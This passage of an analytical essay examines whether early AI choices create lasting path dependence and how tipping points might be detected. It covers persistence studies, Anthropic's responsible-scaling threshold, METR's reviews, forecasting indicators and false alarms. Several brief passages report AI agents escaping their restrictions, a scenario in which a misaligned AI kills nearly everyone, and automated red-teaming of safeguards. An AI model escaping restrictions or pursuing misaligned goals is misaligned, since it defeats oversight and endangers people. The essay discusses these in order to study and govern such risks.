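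Findings like this may be less certain than they look, because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. If ten villages in one valley are poor for the same local reason, they provide little more evidence than one village would. A statistical test that treats them as ten independent cases will make a coincidence look less likely than it is.

*The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) tested whether the results of 28 studies from leading economics journals could easily be coincidences. Kelly replaced each historical cause with artificial data, in which nearby places had similar values but which had no connection with any real event, and checked how often these data explained present differences as well as the real cause did. Some historical causes seemed to have only a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the present so well by accident, yet the artificial data fit better more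 than a third of the time. Many of the historical causes also appeared to explain artificial data that Kelly substituted for the modern outcomes.

Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the method further in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They simulated 250 towns with two unrelated variables, and a common test that ignores the resemblance between neighbours found a strong relationship in 38% of runs, instead of the expected 5% or so. They then re-examined 30 published studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for similarity between neighbours, and only two results remained significant at the usual 5% level. For Dell's study, the probability of a result that strong arising by chance rose from 0.1% to 32% with a simple trend added, and to 19% under their full procedure. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the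 estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

The effects may still be real. Conley and Kelly examined only one leading result from each study, and their method is cautious. It usually divides the map into four large clusters, so the test statistic has to be about 60% larger than usual to count as significant, and many real effects would fail the test. They conclude that the legacies of history could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the available data can't show which.

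Even if all 30 results had held up, they wouldn't settle the dispute between Tarsney and MacAskill. At a rate of one nullifying event in 1,000 years, 82% of effects survive for two centuries. It would take many well-measured cases to distinguish that from a world where effects never fade. Economists also tend to study events whose effects they suspect have lasted, so their findings are a poor guide to how often effects disappear. A fairer sample would consist of decisions that seemed important at the time, whatever happened afterwards.

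An effect can also last even if nobody could have foreseen it. The officials who drew the boundaries of the forced-labour system were not trying to influence children's growth in the 21st century. Tarsney finds the wash-out objection most plausible when it concerns knowledge. People today may be able to improve the distant future but not know which actions would do so.

### When one shock sends countries different ways

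A large shock may have more lasting effects than an ordinary decision. A critical juncture is a shock that turns a small difference between societies into a large one. In the tipping-point model, a shock could leave two similar societies close to the border between basins but on opposite sides of it, and they would keep moving apart after the shock had passed.

*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) takes its main example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. In the 14th century, the Black Death killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population, and the shortage of workers pushed up wages. Lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger. In Western Europe, workers gained power and feudalism weakened. England passed a law capping wages in 1351, although Nagar and Eaves write that Western lords did not cap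 pay. The law proved hard to enforce, so the important difference may have been how much power the lords had, not what they wanted.

The serfdom example is hard to test. East and West differed in many ways before the plague, and serfdom in the East strengthened over several centuries, so other developments, such as growing grain exports, may have contributed. Serfdom also eventually ended, with Russia abolishing it in 1861. Its effects may have lasted longer, but when Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 studies, including one on serfdom, the probability of a result as strong as that study's arising by chance rose from 0.2% to 21%.

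Nagar and Eaves expect AI to be another critical juncture. It affects many industries in different ways and changes much faster than laws do, so countries will at first respond with existing laws. Access to AI is very unequal. Governments also disagree about what they are dealing with, whereas in 2020 most governments agreed that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. The United Arab Emirates sees AI as a way to industrialise, while concern about its harms led Britain to set up the AI Security Institute. Nagar and Eaves predict that countries will diverge most if AI improves quickly and stays concentrated in a few of them. If it improves slowly and spreads quickly, governments will have time to copy what works elsewhere.

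These are good reasons to expect countries to respond differently at first, but they don't show that the differences will last. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered copyright but not privacy. China, by contrast, had introduced rules on deepfakes in 2022. But the American response changed in 2025, when Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, published without the subject's consent.

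The comparison with the Black Death would be closer if a country's early response to AI changed who had the power to revise that response later. Replacing most workers and soldiers with AI might weaken voters and legislators in this way, while a rule about deepfakes leaves their power unchanged.

### Which AI choices show path dependence

An early choice can last for decades because changing it is slow or expensive, yet have no effect on the long-run result. Three features of today's AI industry are plausible candidates for real path dependence, where early choices do affect that result.

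Developers can release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, or keep them private and sell access to the model. Jedlička argues that open releases, such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models, and closed ones, such as GPT-4, already shape the industry in different ways. An open release is irreversible, but its long-run effect could still be small. If another company would have released an equally capable model six months later, the decision only made that capability available six months sooner. The effect would last if someone used the model to cause a catastrophe in those six months, or if so many developers came to build on open models that closed ones could no longer compete. Jedlička's examples show that the two approaches have different effects now, which does not establish that those effects will last.

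A developer's early choices about training may also leave what Jedlička calls "foundational imprints" on later models. He points to Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive requests, and to Elon Musk's description of the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". Neither example is good evidence of path dependence. The refusals are consistent with China's current rules on AI content, so those rules, rather than early choices, could explain them, and Grok's developer can retrain it if Musk changes his mind.

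Early choices about a model's values would have a lasting effect only if those values passed from model to model without fading. Suppose two models differ in their values, and each new generation inherits 80% of the difference. After ten generations only about 11% would remain, so the early choices would have created inertia but no lasting effect. The difference could last or grow if models influenced their successors' training strongly enough. Researchers could test this by having two models with different values each help train a series of successors, giving both the same instructions, and measuring whether the difference shrank.

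The supply of chips is the strongest candidate for path dependence because it has obvious positive feedback. Chips help companies build better AI, which brings in money for more chips. According to Nagar and Eaves, the United States and China have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. But both countries are large and rich, and might have come to dominate AI whatever happened early on, much as Page thought petrol would nearly always beat steam and electricity. Which companies lead within each country may have depended more on chance.

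Nagar and Eaves also describe access to AI as path-dependent on access to the internet, which 2.2 billion people still lack. If those people catch up once they get online, their late start will have been a delay rather than a lock-in.

The United Arab Emirates has spent huge sums on AI chips and talent, and its progress may show whether early leads in computing power last. If latecomers can reach the frontier through spending and stay there, today's distribution of chips mostly reflects who has spent the most so far. If they match the leaders' spending but fall behind again because the leaders' AI is already speeding up work on its successors, the early lead will have become self-reinforcing.

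## Can a tipping point be recognised before it is passed?

Evidence that an early lead in chips has become self-reinforcing may arrive too late to prevent it. A useful warning has to leave enough time to respond before the point of no return. If a change takes eight months to show up in the data and governments then need six months to act, the change has to begin at least 14 months before that point for the warning to be useful.

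The table compares four methods that might give such a warning.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning statistics | A long, regular record of one quantity | That a system recovers more slowly from disturbances | Noise or rapid change can tip a system that shows no slowing |
| Capability measurement | Tests that the newest models still find hard | What AI can do and how fast it is improving | The choice of measure can create or hide jumps, and models outgrow the tests |
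| Thresholds fixed in advance | A measurable limit, someone to measure it and an agreed response | When to act | A company may pass the limit without noticing, or notice and do little |
| Indicators and branch points | Data from inside companies, and forecasts specific enough to be wrong | Which of several futures is becoming more likely | The same evidence may fit several futures |

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

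Some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews the theory and evidence for this slowing. If a fraction e^(−κt) of a small displacement from a system's resting state remains after time t, the recovery rate is κ. In the tipping-point equation, κ falls from 2 when h is 0 to 1.3 when h is 0.2 and 0.19 when h is 0.38. It reaches zero at the threshold, where h is about 0.385 and positive and negative feedback cancel out for small displacements.

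Random shocks push the system all the time, so nobody has to do it on purpose. If measurements are a time Δt apart, a fraction e^(−κΔt) of the displacement at one measurement remains at the next. This fraction is also the correlation between neighbouring measurements, called the lag-one autocorrelation. Slower recovery raises both the autocorrelation and the variance. Shocks of size σ add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2κ times the current variance, so the variance settles at σ²/(2κ). If the recovery rate κ falls from 1 to 0.1 and Δt is 1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance rises tenfold.

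Much of this change comes late. When h is halfway to its threshold, κ has lost only a third of its original value, and at nine tenths of the way it is still 0.56. The signs can also mislead. If shocks become about three times as large, variance rises tenfold even though the system is as stable as before. Autocorrelation would not change in that case, so checking both helps. But autocorrelation can also rise without any loss of stability if each shock lasts longer.

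Tipping caused by noise or rapid change can come without this warning. While h stays at 0.2, the recovery rate stays at 1.3, even if a run of shocks is about to tip the system. In the equation that Ashwin and colleagues used for rapid change, with μ set at 1, the recovery rate is 2 when λ is constant, 1.4 when λ rises at a steady speed of 0.5, and 0.63 at a speed of 0.9. An observer might therefore notice a gradual increase in speed. But if the speed jumps from 0 to 1.1, the system runs away without its recovery slowing first.

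Predicting when a system will tip is harder still. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that a major system of Atlantic currents would collapse between 2025 and 2095. In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of extrapolation with different temperature records and ways of representing the currents, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The method assumes that past trends will continue and uses sea temperatures as a stand-in for the currents, and its results depend on how researchers fill gaps in old records.

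Nobody seems to have published work that applies these statistics to AI and society. Researchers would first have to decide what to measure, since no single number corresponds to x. They would also have little data, because a monthly record starting with ChatGPT's release four years ago would have about 48 entries. Suppose society's recovery rate fell from 1 per month in the first two years to 0.5 per month in the last two. Autocorrelation would rise by 0.24, but the typical error in that comparison would be about 0.25, so researchers couldn't distinguish the rise from chance.

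Outages might offer a more practical test. If a widely used AI service failed now and then, researchers could measure how long hospitals or software companies took to return to normal output. If recovery took longer each year, that would be a sign of deepening reliance. This test could not predict a takeover by a new and far more capable system, because that would be a sudden shock.

### Jumps in ability

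Developers may not see a dangerous ability coming, even though an AI system's abilities are easier to measure than a society's resilience. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

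Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, it improved steadily. They also made image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough measure.

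Small tests can hide progress as well. If a model can solve 0.1% of problems of some kind, it will score zero on a 100-problem test about 90% of the time. A later model that solves 20% will then seem to have gained the ability all at once. On a 10,000-problem test, the earlier model would have solved about ten, and developers could have seen the ability starting to improve.

Later researchers turned this into a method of prediction. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let small models attempt each problem many times, which makes very low success rates measurable. Before training a larger model, they predicted its score on a programming test almost exactly. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task. With more of this training, smaller models could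 do the task, and the researchers used this pattern to estimate how large a model would have to be to do it without extra training. In some cases they could predict an ability using models trained with a quarter of the computing power it would require.

If a company increases its training compute fourfold each year, a prediction of this kind gives a year's notice. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, the notice shrinks to about five weeks. The developers also have to know which ability to test for, because they can't fine-tune a small model on a danger that nobody has thought of.

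Tests are also becoming too easy for the best models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A model that solves every task in a test could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Harder tasks take longer to write and longer for human experts to attempt for comparison, so test makers may fall behind just when progress speeds up.

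Outsiders have less evidence than the companies. Zvi points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could be explained by a single jump at its Mythos model, with progress at the same pace before and after. The scores of its unreleased models ruled that out.

A change of pace also takes time to detect, even with perfect tests. Suppose a company trains a new model every two months, and scores used to rise by one point a month but now rise by two. If individual models typically land three points above or below the trend, the company needs five models, spread over eight months, to get an estimated pace about two standard errors above the old one. In those eight months it makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace.

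### Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research

A company can try to prepare for a tipping point by deciding in advance what it will treat as a warning. Anthropic does so in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The latest version listed in the policy's changelog dates from 8 July.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate.

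That doubling must hold against both the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

Anthropic reached this wording in stages. According to Anthropic (2026), its March 2025 policy separated the ability to automate entry-level research from the ability to accelerate AI development dramatically. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

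The choice of measure can greatly affect when a threshold is passed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If the rule had used self-reported productivity, Anthropic would have passed the threshold long before, though informal staff polls are poor evidence for such a decision.

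The pace of progress could double once and then level off, so meeting the threshold would not prove that progress was running away. The rule also requires that further acceleration seem likely. This addresses the concern about runaway progress more directly, but it relies on a forecast for which the evidence is weakest.

### Whether Anthropic has met it

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this possibility out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In the safety documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later still rated the risk from automated research as low and judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers in ability.

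In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version and, according to Zinner, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

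The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A measurement this imprecise can show that progress has sped up considerably, but not which side of 2 the company is on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, read the policy and the same public evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

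Anthropic changed its position within days in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

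The day before that last filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's progress as a whole rather than a single model.

Letting expectations count is a sensible way to reduce delay. In the example of the five models, a company that waited for clear data would act 16 months of progress too late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on, and the filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

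### Who measures

So far, the company bound by a threshold also decides whether it has reached that threshold. METR's reviews are the main outside check, and they have made a difference. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey whose small sample and coarse questions made it weak evidence.

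For the autumn investigation, Anthropic gave METR interviews with researchers and scores for unreleased models, but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster, and so increase the risk. Both concerns are serious. Anthropic could address them by showing the evidence to a government agency or a second auditor, who could confirm METR's reading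 without publishing the details.

### What follows from meeting a threshold

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite is much looser. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as a plan of action that contains no binding commitments and that the company can change at any time.

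Zinner lists specific measures in the plan: recording all critical AI development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and AI systems, ambitious security research, and systematic tests of alignment. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its goals in October, almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

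At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced further steps alongside an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable.

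Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety work. It also notes that Anthropic's filing of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month. If that was the same delay, the threshold can't have triggered it, because Anthropic didn't announce that it had met the threshold until two weeks later.

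OpenAI instead set a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model would reach this level if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

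OpenAI's halt is a much stronger consequence than Anthropic's, but it might come much later. If progress were five times as fast as before, waiting three months for confirmation would allow 15 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's rule applies at a lower speed and allows for forecasts, but leaves the company free to decide what to do next. A rule that combined Anthropic's early trigger with OpenAI's halt would protect people better than either. It would also put a company at a much greater disadvantage if its rivals kept going, which may be why neither company adopted one.

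### Indicators from inside the companies

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators, since AI could automate much of a company's research without anyone outside knowing. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI or don't specify what companies must report.

To estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, governments would need to know how much chips, data, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks limit research. They would also need data on how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers, which would help them estimate the returns to research effort. To detect the start of an explosion, they would track the share of research contributions that comes from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. To judge whether people still have control,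 they would ask how companies supervise AI in important research decisions and what incidents have occurred.

Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. This would address the weakness of self-reporting but would not settle how to interpret the numbers. METR and Anthropic both had the data and were still very uncertain about what it meant.

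Regulators could also track Ord's generation time, which would have to approach zero for growth to become literally infinite. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Anthropic may have been developing these models at the same time, so the gaps of a month or two between them may not show the length of the loop. A regulator would also need to know which model did the research for which.

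With Anthropic's 14-day wait, each round of AI improvement would take at least two weeks. That would rule out a literal singularity within the company but still allow up to 26 rounds a year. If each round made AI 10% more capable, it would be about twelve times as capable after a year.

Public indicators are easier to obtain but can give false alarms. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Total growth would speed up even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's did, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, which raised Anthropic's share of the total. If OpenAI started with 90% of revenue and grew 3.5-fold a year while Anthropic grew tenfold, total growth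 would be 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

Forecasters can guard against reading too much or too little into new data by naming the decisive evidence before it arrives. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this for the claim that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Under its strict definition, AI would have to help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought this very unlikely but promised to expect advanced AI radically sooner if it proved true.

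Without the strict definition, a forecaster could accept or dismiss almost any survey result. The 12-fold gain that staff later reported to METR, for instance, doesn't meet the definition, because they were estimating their own output at their own tasks.

Evidence should change a forecast only to the extent that it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose someone gives runaway progress a 20% chance, and thinks the pace of progress is 90% likely to double before a runaway and 60% likely to double before a levelling-off. Seeing it double should raise their estimate only to 27%. If they instead saw progress keep accelerating for a year with a fixed supply of chips, and thought this ten times as likely before a runaway as before a levelling-off, their estimate should rise to 71%.

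Forecasters did not all respond in this way to METR's November report. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. After the report, many people brought their forecasts forward. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* welcomes the direction of these changes but argues that most of the evidence had been available for months in what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about themselves. If the report's readers had listed in the spring what evidence would persuade them, they could have checked whether the report contained any of it.

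### Scenarios with forks

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, goes further with a detailed, dated story. Its main fork comes in October 2027, when a leaked memo reveals that the leading company's strongest AI is probably misaligned, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they continue, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and build systems they can supervise, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

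A scenario like this is almost certain to be wrong as a whole. If it has 20 independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 12%. It is still useful because readers can check the steps one at a time and prepare for the decision at the fork.

Checks of the scenario against events have given different results. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. After METR's report, Zvi estimated that the acceleration at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. The results may differ partly because the first check covered many quantities and the second covered the speed of research at one company. Anyone who concluded from the February result that the scenario was alarmist would have had to reverse that judgement by November.

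Events have matched the general theme of the fork better than its structure. OpenAI faced evidence in 2026 that its agents were escaping their restrictions, and it had to decide whether to continue. But this happened more than a year earlier than in the story, with weaker systems, and the company paused, made repairs and resumed. Such decisions may come up many times, and a company that usually chooses well may still choose badly once. A scenario with one dramatic vote could lead officials to wait for a clear turning point that never comes.

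Accurate dates also don't confirm what *AI 2027* says would follow each choice. Progress could match its timetable exactly until the fork, and the AI could then turn out to be harmless, or the slowdown could fail to make it safe.

### False alarms and missed ones

Any method sensitive enough to catch a rare event will also give false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of passing a dangerous tipping point, and a method gives an alarm in 90% of the years when this is about to happen and in 10% of other years. About one alarm in six will be genuine. Acting on every alarm may still be right. If a response causes a loss of 1 unit and reliably prevents a loss of 50, it prevents an average loss of about 8 units per alarm. If the response causes a loss of 10, people should wait for better evidence or first try a response that causes a smaller loss.

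This favours cheap, reversible measures. Governments could respond to a slight suspicion by requiring reports from companies and to a stronger one by placing auditors inside them, and reserve a halt in training for the strongest. The cheaper measures would also produce the data needed to decide on the expensive ones.

False alarms harm the companies too. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding its Mythos model back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. If a company holds models back several times and no danger appears, its leaders and investors will be less willing to do so again. If one false alarm halves the chance that anyone responds to the next, it removes half the protection that the next alarm would have given, in addition to causing the original delay.

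A missed alarm could do far more harm than a false one, and there might be no chance to learn from it. But treating the most alarming forecast as certain would also be dangerous. In one essay, thezvi thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027 and rejects both plans that depend on having longer and plans that have no fallback if it doesn't arrive that year. A government that used up its money and public support on a single emergency year would have little left if the tipping point came in 2030.
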